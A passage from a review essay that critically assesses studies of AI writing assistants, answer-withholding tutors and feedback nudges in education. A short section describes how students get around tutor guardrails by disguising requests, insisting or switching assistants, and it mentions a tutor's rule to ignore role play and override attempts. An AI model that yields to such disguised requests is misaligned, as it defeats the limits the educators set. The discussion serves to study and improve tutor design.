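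This is weak evidence that students at Michigan were still doing their own thinking. Teachers there had been moving back towards exams and other supervised work, and they may have marked essays more strictly as the average essay improved. If a student used to write B essays and now hands in B essays from ChatGPT, his grade stays the same however little he learns.

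## Do writing tools built to preserve thinking change what students do?

Supervised exams are one response to bypassing. Several research groups have tried another, building writing assistants with scaffolds meant to keep students thinking. Students use these scaffolds when a teacher introduces them in class, but there is hardly any evidence about whether they would still use them with ChatGPT open in another tab, or whether they write better on their own afterwards.

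### How VISAR works

VISAR (Zhang, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2023), one of the more elaborate tools, shows a text editor beside a map of the writer's argument. Each box holds one piece of the argument, such as the main claim, a supporting point, a counterargument or some evidence. Lines between the boxes show how the pieces relate, such as whether one supports or attacks another. The writer can edit either the map or the text, and VISAR updates the other to match.

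In the paper's example, a student called Alice has to argue that universities should require courses outside a student's own field. She types that claim and clicks "Elaborate". VISAR lists broad aspects she could discuss, such as career preparation and critical thinking. She picks two, and it lists specific points under each, such as adapting to a fast-changing job market. She picks the points she wants, looks over the outline and clicks "Generate" to get a draft paragraph for each point.

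Alice can then select a paragraph and ask for "argumentative sparks", which are supporting evidence, counterarguments or logical weaknesses. If she picks a counterargument, VISAR can write a paragraph presenting it, and if she picks a weakness, VISAR offers a revision that fixes it.

The drafts are deliberately rough. They have the form and logical flow of a finished essay, but their factual details are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues intend the drafts as prototypes, so that a writer will see her plan written out, notice what is missing and go back to the map.

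VISAR leaves the writer less thinking to do than the label "cognition-preserving" suggests. Alice can turn one sentence into a drafted essay by picking items from lists. Choosing among reasons takes some judgement, but she never has to come up with one. In terms of the generation effect, she is closer to the students who read "fast" on a card than to those who had to produce the word themselves.

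The first study of VISAR doesn't show how much this matters, because it measured students' opinions and not their learning. Twelve university students spent 20 minutes planning an essay with each of three tools: VISAR, a plain text editor and a simple GPT-3.5 tool. They rated VISAR best for finding and organising arguments, though one worried that it made people less creative. When another asked for evidence, VISAR produced only a statement that scientific research might support the point, without naming any.

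### One week in a writing course

*Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 49 students who used VISAR in a first-year writing course at a private US university. Three sections of the course each had the tool for a week. The students had already drafted an argumentative essay on a topic of their choice. In a 75-minute class, an instructor demonstrated VISAR, and the students then used it to revise their drafts.

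VISAR logged these events over 66 writing sessions:

| What students did | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the text in a box on the map | 998 | 63% |
| Added, deleted or rearranged boxes | 118 | 7% |
| Asked for sparks | 202 | 13% |
| Asked for elaboration | 163 | 10% |
| Asked for a new version of draft text | 95 | 6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that when a tool offers structured support for planning, students "naturally choose" to use it. They contrast this with earlier studies in which students had AI do their thinking.

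However, the 6 percent figure is very weak evidence of who did the thinking. Suppose Paul asks for a new draft once, gets 300 words, and then changes one word in each of 15 boxes. VISAR would log one draft request and 15 edits, so only 6 percent of his events would be requests for text, although the AI wrote almost everything.

The figure also depends on what it is compared with. Students made 460 requests to the AI, and about a fifth of these, or roughly two per student, were for new draft text. Even that count may be too low, because in the 2023 version of VISAR a request for elaboration or a counterargument could also lead the AI to write a paragraph.

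A few very active sessions probably account for much of the map editing, since the average session had 23 events with a standard deviation of 37. Yang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the sessions into three groups. In 40 sessions, students used VISAR lightly, mainly to explore ideas through elaboration. In 22, they made heavy use of the map, the sparks and draft generation. In the other four, they worked on the map far more than in the rest. Because the algorithm sorted sessions rather than students, the same student could appear in more than one group, although the paper treats the groups as types of student.

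In the 22 mixed sessions, students used the scaffolds heavily but also had the AI generate a lot of text. Offering students a scaffold evidently doesn't ensure that they will use it instead of generated text.

### Did students "naturally choose" the scaffolds?

The setting favoured the scaffolds. Paul is most tempted when he has an empty page, but these students already had a draft, so generating one would have saved them less work. An instructor had also just shown them the planning features. One instructor told Yang and colleagues that bringing in AI early "might do way too much of the work for them", which suggests that the timing mattered.

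VISAR's generated drafts were also a poor shortcut. Participants in the 2023 study had complained that the drafts sounded robotic and repetitive. A student who wanted finished text would have done better with ChatGPT. VISAR's count of draft requests would miss any text generated there or with another outside assistant, and Yang and colleagues report no measure of whether students used one.

The study also had no comparison group, so the same students might have planned just as much with a plain text editor, or with an ordinary chatbot and the same lesson on how to use it. It is reasonable evidence that students will try planning features in a class organised around them, but it doesn't justify the word "naturally".

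### Did their writing improve?

Yang and colleagues also examined how students' use of VISAR was related to the quality of their essays. They collected 66 essays and dropped 29 that were incomplete, off-topic or otherwise unsuitable. An experienced writing teacher scored the other 37 on five aspects of argument. The researchers then estimated how each score varied with the use of each feature, holding use of the others constant.

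Students who asked for more sparks wrote essays with clearer claims, better evidence and a better progression from section to section. Students who asked for more new drafts scored lower on all three, and on the logic connecting evidence to claims. The average score for clarity of claims was 3.9, and it was 0.88 points higher with each standard deviation increase in spark requests and 0.90 points lower with each standard deviation increase in draft requests. Students who worked more on the map wrote essays with better logic and treatment of counterarguments, while elaboration made no clear difference.

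Repeatedly asking for drafts may have replaced students' own reasoning, as Yang and colleagues suggest. But they didn't adjust for how good each essay was before the student opened VISAR. Weak writers may have asked for new drafts because their old ones were bad, and strong writers may have been more eager to look for objections. The results are also unstable because Yang and colleagues estimated 20 relationships from only 37 essays.

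Even if sparks did improve the essays, the students may not have learned to argue better. VISAR supplies evidence and objections, so a better score may partly reflect the AI's ideas. Nobody asked the students to write without the tool afterwards, so the essays only show how well they wrote with it.

The best evidence of learning is a quiz that 14 students in one section took before and after using VISAR. Their average rose from 5.79 to 7.50 out of 8. However, the questions were the same both times, so students could remember them and watch for the answers, and an instructor taught the students between the two quizzes. The quiz also covered rules of argumentative writing, such as whether every main claim needs evidence and whether a rebuttal needs its own paragraph, so higher scores don't show that students got better at thinking of rebuttals.

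### Script&Shift against a plain chatbot

A randomised experiment can deal with several of these problems. Siddiqui and colleagues, whose study supplied the advertising essays that illustrated knowledge telling and transforming, randomly assigned 90 undergraduates to three groups of 30. One group wrote with Script&Shift, which lets writers arrange pieces of an essay in layers and call on specialised AI helpers, such as "Idea Ivy" for brainstorming and "Feedback Felix" for comments. Another used an ordinary AI chat window, and the third had no AI. Both AI groups used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

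Essays written with Script&Shift contained more sentences that drew inferences from the sources than essays in either of the other groups, and more sentences that evaluated the sources than essays written with the chatbot. The groups did not clearly differ in three other types of knowledge transforming, including synthesis. These results come from a single sitting of about an hour and a half with students recruited online.

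Students who used the chatbot rated their sense of control over their writing at 3.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.6 for those who used Script&Shift and 5.8 for those who wrote without AI. Yet students in both AI groups agreed about equally that the AI had not replaced their writing. The interface clearly affected how much control students felt they had, but it's hard to tell from these answers how much of the work they did.

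In the Script&Shift group, students who used the AI features more often had more transforming sentences in their essays, with a correlation of 0.61. Siddiqui and colleagues think this may reflect active engagement, but it could also appear if Claude wrote many of those sentences.

The essays' overall marks averaged 5.3 with Script&Shift, 5.0 without AI and 4.5 with the chatbot, but these differences weren't reliable. The gap between the two AI groups is about 0.3 standard deviations, and an experiment with 30 students per group can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.7 or more, so the marks can't rule out a useful benefit. Siddiqui and colleagues barred students from using other aids and didn't test their writing later without AI.

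### Do Socratic questions help?

Script&Shift and VISAR can both write text for students. Other designers have tried making the assistant ask questions, so that students have to supply the ideas. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a tool that gives no feedback while a person is writing. When the writer asks for an analysis, a language model identifies the claims and the reasons given for them, then checks whether each reason supports its claim. A chatbot then asks about one doubtful link at a time, with questions like "how does Y actually support X?" The tool waits until the writer has put the problem into words before adding a comment to the text as a reminder to fix it.

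This leaves more of the thinking to the writer than VISAR's list of weaknesses does. But the questions are useful only if the analysis is right. The model correctly judged 87 of 100 test pairs of statements. If it did equally well on an essay with ten links between reasons and claims, it would misjudge about one of them. One writer complained that the chatbot had asked about something the next few sentences already answered.

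*Critical Inker* offers almost no evidence about effects on students. Hugenroth and colleagues tried the tool with seven people, four using its Socratic chatbot and three using a version that highlighted and explained errors. The participants' comments were mostly favourable, but the researchers did not compare the tool with a plain chatbot or test learning.

Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, tested a similar idea in four Swiss secondary school classes. Their chatbot, MAIKE, first asks about a weakness in the student's argument and then helps the student plan a revision, without supplying any wording. In their invented example, a student writes that AI makes learning easier because it gives answers quickly. MAIKE asks how getting the right answer shows that she has learned. She realises she might only have copied it, and narrows her claim.

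The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to use either MAIKE or a simpler educational chatbot with the same language model and interface. The simpler chatbot was also instructed not to write for students, so the experiment tested what structured questioning adds to that restriction. Students wrote a first draft alone and then had about an hour to revise it with their chatbot.

Among MAIKE's users, 56 percent of messages were about ideas, compared with 44 percent in the group that used a simpler chatbot. MAIKE's users also went back to the chatbot more often after editing. Yet 12 of the 30 MAIKE users improved their essay scores, almost the same share as in the other group, where 13 of 32 did. The logic of the argument improved in five essays with MAIKE and eleven with the simpler chatbot, but three essays got worse overall with the simpler chatbot and none did with MAIKE.

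These numbers are too small to show that either chatbot is better, and the scoring was unreliable. The researchers dropped two of the five qualities that the two teachers scored because the teachers agreed so poorly on them. The analysis also leaves out three students who mostly went off topic, tried to hack the chatbot or asked it to write the essay. Excluding them is understandable in a study of how people use a tool, but students who try to get around a scaffold are the most important ones to reach.

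MAIKE users who more often followed a discussion of ideas with a substantial edit tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.49, compared with −0.14 in the other group). This was one of 13 measures the researchers explored, so the result may be due to chance, but it's plausible that a good conversation does little for an essay unless the student then changes the text.

*Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026), a report on an introductory computing course, describes a similar gap between effort and results. Students following a structured procedure checked and changed the AI's output a great deal, but using AI brought no detectable advantage in marks. The average mark was already close to the maximum, and students mostly used AI for grammar and style, which counted for few of the marks.

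Favero and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ehsan Namaziandost and Mark Feng Teng in which learners of English improved more in critical thinking and argumentation with a Socratic assistant than with a generic chatbot or no AI. Socratic questioning may therefore help in some settings, although the Swiss experiment found no clear improvement in essays.

### What happens when the scaffold is gone?

By Pea's standard, a scaffold has worked if students keep using the strategy it supports after it is removed. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this, though with 297 adults writing workplace briefs. Half of them had to fill in panels about their readers, their goals and how to break up the task before the AI drafted anything. Everyone then wrote a second brief with an ordinary AI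 assistant and no panels.

People who had used the panels gave the AI clearer goals in the second task, and their briefs scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Three days later, 54 percent of them recalled the topic of the second brief, compared with 38 percent of the others. Only about half of participants came back for this follow-up.

But participants could still use the AI for the second brief, so the experiment tested whether they directed an assistant better, not whether they wrote better on their own. Many still asked the AI to do the whole task. Thirty-seven percent of those who had used the panels pasted in much of the task's wording as their prompt, compared with 44 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

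People also rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding when it came with the panels. This fits the prediction that people dislike added effort even when it helps, and it suggests they may turn off a scaffold if they can.

### What would an adequate test need?

None of the studies of essay-writing tools combined the conditions needed to find out whether a scaffold would make Paul work more like Ines:

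| Tool | People | Compared with | Other assistants | Later unaided essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISAR, in class | 49 | Nothing | Not reported | No |
| Script&Shift | 90 | Chatbot, or no AI | Barred | No |
| Critical Inker | 7 | Errors highlighted | Not reported | No |
| MAIKE | 65 | Chatbot that also withheld text | Barred | No |

In *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked 30 writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers to review Writor, an assistant that comments on drafts without supplying text to copy. The reviewers thought its approach to feedback was at least as good as that of commercial chatbots, and educators sceptical of AI were the most favourable. The reviewers may be right about good teaching, but their approval doesn't show how students would use the tool, and students might still prefer a chatbot that writes their essays.

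A better experiment would randomly offer VISAR to half of a large group of students for a term. All the students would write their usual homework essays and could use an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT as much as they liked.

The study can test choice only if students have free access to that assistant. If the researchers ban it for everyone, they can learn whether VISAR helps students who have no easier option. If they ban it only for the VISAR group, they can't separate the effect of VISAR from the effect of the ban. A third group writing without any AI would also help show whether VISAR improves on unaided practice or only does less harm than a chatbot.

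The researchers would have to record what students did in both tools, including what they pasted into their essays. They should also count every student offered VISAR, including those who never opened it. Favero and colleagues cite logs from more than 14,000 students, about half of whom made no changes after getting AI feedback. Analyzing only the students who responded to a scaffold could make it look far more effective than it would be for a whole class.

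Finally, everyone would write a supervised essay without AI, on a new question, several weeks after last using the tools. Teachers would grade it without knowing who had been offered VISAR. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) did include a task without the AI assistant, but students did it straight away, and the paper says this can't show lasting learning.

Such an experiment would need about 400 students in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and more if it assigned whole classes instead of individuals. A smaller study could still measure how often students open a scaffold when ChatGPT is just as easy to reach.

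Measuring both use and unaided writing would also show why a tool failed. If students hardly opened VISAR, its designers would need to make it more attractive or teachers would have to require it. If students used it all term and still argued no better about zoos without it, then choosing points and rearranging boxes probably wasn't the practice they needed.

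## Do guardrails that withhold answers protect learning?

Both chatbots in the MAIKE experiment had a guardrail against writing essays, so comparing them can't show whether it protects learning. The best evidence comes from school mathematics, where an AI tutor that gave hints prevented the harm that plain GPT-4 did, but pupils learned no more with it than with their textbooks.

### Hints against plain GPT-4

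Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions that together covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked through practice problems and then took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and marks for both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

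The classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice. All pupils had their textbooks and notes. Some classes were also randomly assigned GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT's, and others were assigned GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had a guardrail.

Both tutors ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their instructions, which appear in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. GPT Base had to help with the problem and follow the pupil's instructions, so a pupil could tell it to give the answer. GPT Tutor had to ask for the pupil's own work first, start with as little information as possible, give more if the pupil still struggled, and never reveal the full solution. It also had the correct solution and teachers' notes on likely mistakes. For a problem on finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, the teachers expected some pupils to read the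 slope off as 2 and wrote down how GPT Tutor should respond.

The table shows average scores out of 100, after adjusting for earlier grades and other differences:

| Pupils practised with | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base as well | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor as well | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. In the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, a difference of 5.4 points out of 100 (95 percent confidence interval: about 1 to 10 points). A simpler comparison of averages, which the researchers had planned in advance, gives a loss of 3.5 points. GPT Base probably did some harm, but 17 percent is an uncertain estimate of how much.

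On the exam, GPT Tutor's users scored 0.4 points below the pupils without AI, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from 3 points worse to 2 points better. The guarded version therefore removed most or all of the harm, but there is no sign that it taught more than a textbook. Its users more than doubled their practice scores but showed no measurable gain on the exam half an hour later. They still rated their exam performance higher than the pupils without AI rated theirs. GPT Base's users didn't notice that they had done worse.

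The experiment also can't show how much of the protection came from withholding answers. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes as well, and no class used a tutor that had those materials but could give answers.

### Did pupils copy, or did GPT-4 mislead them?

The missing comparison matters because GPT Base was often wrong. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51 percent of the time. Perhaps pupils did badly in the exam because they had learned faulty methods from it.

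If pupils had learned faulty reasoning from GPT Base, their exam scores should have fallen most on problems that matched the practice problems it reasoned about wrongly. Bastani and colleagues found no detectable sign of this. Pupils who were following the working should also have caught more of GPT Base's arithmetic slips than its errors of reasoning, but both lowered practice scores by about the same amount. The researchers conclude that most pupils were copying.

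The pupils' messages support this. In the first session, 67 percent of opening messages to GPT Base pasted in the question or asked for the answer, and in the fourth session 62 percent still did. With GPT Tutor, the most common opening message in the fourth session was an attempted answer (24 percent). Models in 2026 make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so a pupil who copies from one today would get better practice marks and have even less reason to stop copying.

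### The assistance dilemma

Withholding answers fits the research on generation, but the research on worked examples suggests that beginners should see complete solutions. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this conflict the assistance dilemma in 2007. They worked with Cognitive Tutors, mathematics programs that check each step a pupil takes and offer hints on request. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, they didn't expect either side to win the debate between direct instruction and discovery, and hoped to work out how much help suits each goal and level of knowledge.

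Human tutors also have to decide how much help to give. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a 1975 study by David Wood and David Middleton in which young children learned to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to take the next step. Three tutors instead showed the child the whole assembly and asked the child to repeat it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

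People can still learn from help that shows them a method. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave some of their 274 participants help written by ChatGPT on mathematics problems. Scores rose by 17 percent with this help and by 1.85 percent without any. It was easier to outperform the comparison group here than in Turkey, where pupils without AI had their books. Still, the result suggests that explanation itself wasn't the problem with GPT Base.

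### Gaming the system

In older tutoring programs, a pupil who kept asking for hints on a step eventually reached one that gave the answer. Designers included this last hint so nobody would stay stuck, but some pupils learned to click straight through to it.

Students who *game the system*, as researchers call it, commonly ask for help again and again until the answer appears, or try one answer after another until the program accepts one. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10 to 40 percent of students do one or the other at least some of the time, across the systems it reviews.

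In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) studied off-task behaviour in general and found that gaming the tutor was much more strongly associated with poor learning than any other off-task behaviour they observed. How often a student gamed predicted her final test score as well as her prior knowledge did.

That doesn't prove gaming caused the low scores, since pupils who are lost or don't care may game more and learn less. *Detection and Analysis of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in ITS* also notes that gaming harms some students but not others. A pupil who clicks through hints for a step she has already mastered loses very little.

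Guessing may also have made GPT Tutor look better than it was. Its instructions required it to tell pupils whether a proposed answer was right, so they could try one number after another. Bastani and colleagues counted attempted answers as constructive, but a pupil who asked "is f(0) = 6" might have worked it out or guessed.

### Getting around a guardrail

Paul has more ways to get around a chatbot's restrictions than a hint button's. He can rephrase a forbidden request as something harmless, such as a request for a sample essay. If that fails, he can keep insisting that he is stuck, or open another assistant. GPT Tutor had instructions to ignore role play and attempts to override its rules, which guard against disguised requests but can't stop a pupil from opening another assistant. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and a member of staff made sure that pupils used no other website, so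 the experiment tested the guardrail only where pupils could not switch to another assistant.

Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, measured what happens when leaving takes one click. They gave 885 students on a large programming course a chatbot that explained concepts but wouldn't write code. Once a student had started a chat, a "See Solution" button removed the restriction. Over three tasks:

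| Used "See Solution" for | Students | Average mark in supervised exams |
|---|---|---|
| No task | 50% | 73 |
| One task | 18% | 72 |
| Two tasks | 18% | 73 |
| All three | 14% | 66 |

Half the students used the button to switch off the guardrail at least once, though all three tasks together were worth about 0.1% of the course grade. Students who pressed it occasionally got normal exam marks, and only those who pressed it every time did worse. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely to press it every time as those in the top quarter. Pressing the button may not have lowered anyone's marks, because one lab is a tiny part of a course and weaker students had more reason to press it.

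Students' reasons for using the button included needing help, time pressure, poor self-control and curiosity. Time pressure may matter less than they thought, because students who started on the last day were no more likely to use the button than those who started in the middle of the week.

The setting encouraged students to press it. The teacher had said they were welcome to do so, and in the first task they were told to ask the chatbot for the code, which it then refused to write. Kapoor and colleagues also gave the problem text to the unrestricted version but not to the guarded one, so the guarded chatbot was less useful than it could have been. Probably fewer than half of students would go out of their way to avoid a well-made tutor.

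Rates for the other routes are harder to find. Hou and colleagues built a programming tutor that only asked questions, and it dropped that restriction in one session in six. They had designed it to do so when a learner said they were giving up or after a set number of rounds, so this rate is closer to a measure of how often learners ran out of patience than of how often they got around the restriction. A tutor's logs don't show when learners switch to another tool, because that conversation happens elsewhere.

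One instructor interviewed for *Relying on LLMs* (2026) thought the approach pointless for this reason. The instructor argued that students who want to learn will do so in any mode, and the rest will "simply switch to LLMs that provide answers". That seems too pessimistic. Many of the physics students described earlier said they used AI for solutions more often than was good for them, and a two-second wait changed how people copied pictures. The bother of opening another window might sometimes keep students like these from switching. Five instructors in the same study wanted guardrails on by default when students ask for help with writing or programming quizzes.

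### When another question doesn't help

A guardrail can also fail students who never try to get around it. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 1,260 sessions from an introductory chemistry course. The tutor, based on GPT-4o, had instructions to help students plan a solution but never solve the problem for them. The researchers treated a mistake, a hesitant answer or a request for help as a sign that a student was stuck.

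After the first such message, the student's next answer was completely correct 40 percent of the time. By the sixth in a row, the rate had fallen to 19 percent. The drop was steepest for students who asked for help, from 47 percent to 12.5 percent.

Questions worked best at the start. When one of the tutor's planned questions didn't help the student make progress, asking another led to a correct answer 28 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when the tutor addressed the mistake instead. One session in five ended before the student had sent ten messages or begun to work out the solution. Most of these students had kept returning to the question of which chemical concepts were relevant. Even after they discussed a strategy, 60 percent of their next messages were about concepts again, compared with 18 percent for students who got further.

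The tutor's responses weren't assigned at random, so it may have addressed mistakes mostly when they were obvious. A pointed correction can also make the next answer easy, so getting that answer right doesn't necessarily show learning. The results are much better evidence that repeated questions lose students than that corrections teach them.

Part of the problem is that telling a model not to give the answer doesn't tell it what to do instead. Ahtisham and colleagues sent 150 messages from stuck students to GPT-5.6. When told only to act as a tutor, it gave the answer about half the time. When told to guide the student and not give the answer, it asked a question every time and never offered even a partial answer. The chemistry tutor, which had much longer instructions, gave a hint or partial answer in 39 percent of cases. It ran on an older model, so the instructions may not explain the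 whole difference.

In one case, a student working with a sample of two cobalt isotopes thought the sample's average atomic mass was greater than either isotope's. GPT-5.6 with the short rule asked how to write the two isotopes' shares in algebra. The chemistry tutor explained that an average must lie between the two masses, then asked how to use that fact to find the shares. A student who doesn't know what a weighted average is can use the tutor's reply, but probably not the first one.

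### Does withholding hurt weaker students most?

There are good reasons to expect that withholding answers will fail some learners. A hint, like any desirable difficulty, helps only learners who can take the next step from it. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged less skilled learners and made them rely on the system more. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which pupils using an assistant that only asked questions did the minimum at first and eventually refused to take part.

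The Turkish experiment didn't find this. Pupils who used GPT Tutor scored about 1.4 points lower in the exam than similar pupils without AI if their earlier grades were below the median, and 0.5 points higher if their grades were above it. The gap between these two results could easily be due to chance. But GPT Tutor was less strict than a tutor that only asks questions, because it could give more information to pupils who kept struggling, including the next step. The pupils also had a teacher in the room and couldn't leave the session when they got fed up.

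### Help that rises and fades

If both too much and too little help can do harm, a tutor could start with little help and adjust it after each success or failure, as the tutor with the wooden blocks did. Some tutoring programs followed the same rule before language models existed, but they could check whether each step was right. A chatbot often has to decide how much help to give based on a message that doesn't answer its question.

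Hou and colleagues designed CoMeT, a Python tutor, to adjust its help in both directions. They divided each task into a few decisions. In a program that calculates bus fares, for example, the learner has to decide whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. If she is stuck, CoMeT goes through these stages:

1. It names the decision and points to the part of the task that bears on it.
2. It repeats the question with a specific hint.
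3. It works through a smaller problem of the same kind and asks her to apply the reasoning to her own.
4. It makes that one decision itself, explains why, and builds with it.

As soon as she uses the help, CoMeT returns to the lightest kind. It checks her message for signs of this using patterns the researchers wrote in advance. If the patterns don't settle it, a language model judges the message, and in unclear cases a long enough message counts as using the help.

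In the experiment, 131 adults each completed three Python tasks, one with CoMeT, one with the question-only tutor, and one with an assistant that wrote whatever they asked for. CoMeT left learners as much to decide as the question-only tutor did but frustrated them less. It gave the full answer in one in sixteen sessions, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor.

That last comparison is too favorable to CoMeT because it leaves out the individual decisions CoMeT took over at the fourth stage. CoMeT also put its own plans or code into learners' workspaces twice as often as the unrestricted assistant did. Hou and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, arguing that a tutor can do a lot of the work as long as the learner first has to face the important decisions.

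Nobody took an unaided test, so we don't know whether people learn more this way. The analysis also leaves out 31 of the 162 people who began, nearly all because they didn't finish the three tasks. Anyone who quit because a tutor annoyed them would be among those 31, so the sample is poorly suited to judging the downsides of withholding help. A patient learner could also game CoMeT by ignoring three rounds of help and waiting for the fourth, much as pupils gamed the old hint buttons.

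### Rules for the student

Another approach is to leave the answers available but change what students ask for. Maier and colleagues tried this with feedback, and Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, tried it with training. On a four-week summer course in probability and statistics at the University of Tehran, one group practised without AI, one used GPT-4o mini freely, and one used the same model after learning rules such as asking for reasoning before answers, asking for one step at a time, and checking the model's output. All three groups took quizzes without help, and a final exam two weeks after the last quiz.

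The training changed behaviour somewhat. Three raters checked the chats against six rules and found that trained students followed 3.2 of them on average, compared with 2.4 for students who used the model freely. Amanlou and colleagues also describe a "promising pattern" of better results on unaided quizzes with guided use.

However, they defined the groups in that comparison by behaviour. They moved two students who had used AI well without training into the guided group, and two trained students who had ignored the rules out of it. They did this before looking at the results, but it can still create a difference where none exists. Suppose the training is useless and each group has twelve students, six keen ones who score 80 and six others who score 60. Both groups average 70. Now move two keen students into the guided group and two of the others out:

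| Group | Keen students | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 8 | 4 | 73.3 |
| Free use | 4 | 8 | 66.7 |

Guided use now appears to add almost seven points. The final analysis included only 37 students, about a dozen per group, so moving four of them makes a large difference to the result. Amanlou and colleagues accept that the comparison shows an association, not that the training caused the difference.

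### What would a guardrail on essays withhold?

A mathematics tutor can withhold the solution, but an essay has no single equivalent, because the student may be supposed to work out the claim, the reasons, the outline or the wording. Instructors in *Relying on LLMs* proposed an assistant that questions students and then generates an outline. That would stop Paul from getting a finished essay, but it would also spare Ines the work of deciding which of her reasons to drop.

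Advice about an essay can also easily become part of the essay, as it did when students in Fan and colleagues' study pasted in their chatbot's replies. A pupil given a hint about the slope of a line still has to find the equation, but a sentence explaining what is wrong with a paragraph may fit into that paragraph without changes.

CoMeT's stages could be adapted to some of these decisions. If Ines can't think of an objection to her claim about advertising, an assistant could first ask who pays for the advertisements, then ask what those companies want in return. Next it could show her how an essay on zoos deals with an objection, and only then give her an objection to answer. But CoMeT's designers knew in advance which decisions each program required, and could run the finished code to see whether it worked. Ines may choose a claim that no teacher has prepared for, and no test can settle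 whether she has answered the objection well.

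## Can people be led to offload less while answers stay available?

If a school's AI tutor refuses to write a student's essay, the student can open another assistant that will. So some researchers have left the answers available and tried to change what people ask for. They have shown people how they were using the AI, charged them for help, made them decide before seeing its advice, or told them how to study with it. Some of these methods changed what people did, at least for an hour. The clearest gain in learning came from three emails to econometrics students in Chile. None of the experiments tested whether people later wrote better essays on their own.

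### Feedback after every problem

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues had 704 adults in the UK practise fractions online. Each person worked through ten problems, such as (1/2 ÷ 3/5) − 1/9, and saw the correct answer after each one. They then took a test of six new problems without help. Four of the five groups could use an AI assistant while practising. By default, it explained the method or named the next step, but it gave the full answer as soon as anyone explicitly asked for it.

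After each problem, half of the people with the assistant read a short note about how they had used it. A language model wrote the note from their chat, describing what they had asked for and how that affected the practice they got, and giving them one thing to judge for themselves. For someone who had asked for the answer, an acceptable note could include the words "the practice on this one was reading it rather than doing it". A bar showed how the work had been split, on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant".

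The notes never advised people to use the assistant less. Maier and colleagues worried that people would follow such advice just to please the researchers, and in the data this would look the same as people learning to manage their own use.

For half of the people with the assistant, a correct answer earned fewer points if they had asked for more help. It earned 10 points if they had asked for nothing or only for guidance, 5 for part of the working, and 1 for the full answer. Everyone else earned 10 points for any correct answer. The points weren't worth any money.

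| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI and reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and reward | 139 | 10% | 64% |

### What does half the odds mean?

Maier and colleagues report that feedback had an odds ratio of 0.47 for asking for an answer and 1.51 for getting a test question right. Someone who asks for the answer to half the problems has odds of 1 to 1, and a ratio of 0.47 lowers those odds to 0.47 to 1, or 32 percent of problems. Someone who asks for the answer to 5 percent of problems would fall to about 2.4 percent.

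The change in the table is therefore smaller than "halving the odds" suggests. About 60 percent of the AI-only group never asked for an answer, so feedback could not have reduced requests from people like them. Averaged over everyone, feedback cut the share of problems on which people asked for the answer by 5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 9). It raised test scores by 5.3 points, about a third of a question, or 0.16 standard deviations.

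The test result is also rather uncertain. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which includes 1, the value that would mean no effect. The improvement counts as statistically significant because Maier and colleagues had decided in advance to test only for an improvement. It would have fallen just short of significance in a two-sided test. The evidence that people asked for fewer answers is somewhat stronger.

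Even if the improvement is real, there is no sign that people learned more with the assistant and feedback than by practising alone. The feedback group scored 67 percent and the group without AI scored 65. The AI-only group's 62 percent wasn't clearly lower either, so using the assistant may have done little harm for feedback to undo. Maier and colleagues think many people didn't get answers from the assistant because they had to ask for them explicitly. That may well be right, but no group used an assistant that volunteered answers, so the experiment can't show how much having to ask mattered.

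Just under 40 percent of people in both the feedback group and the AI-only group asked for an answer at least once. But after asking for the answer to one problem, people with feedback asked again on the next problem 56 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people without feedback.

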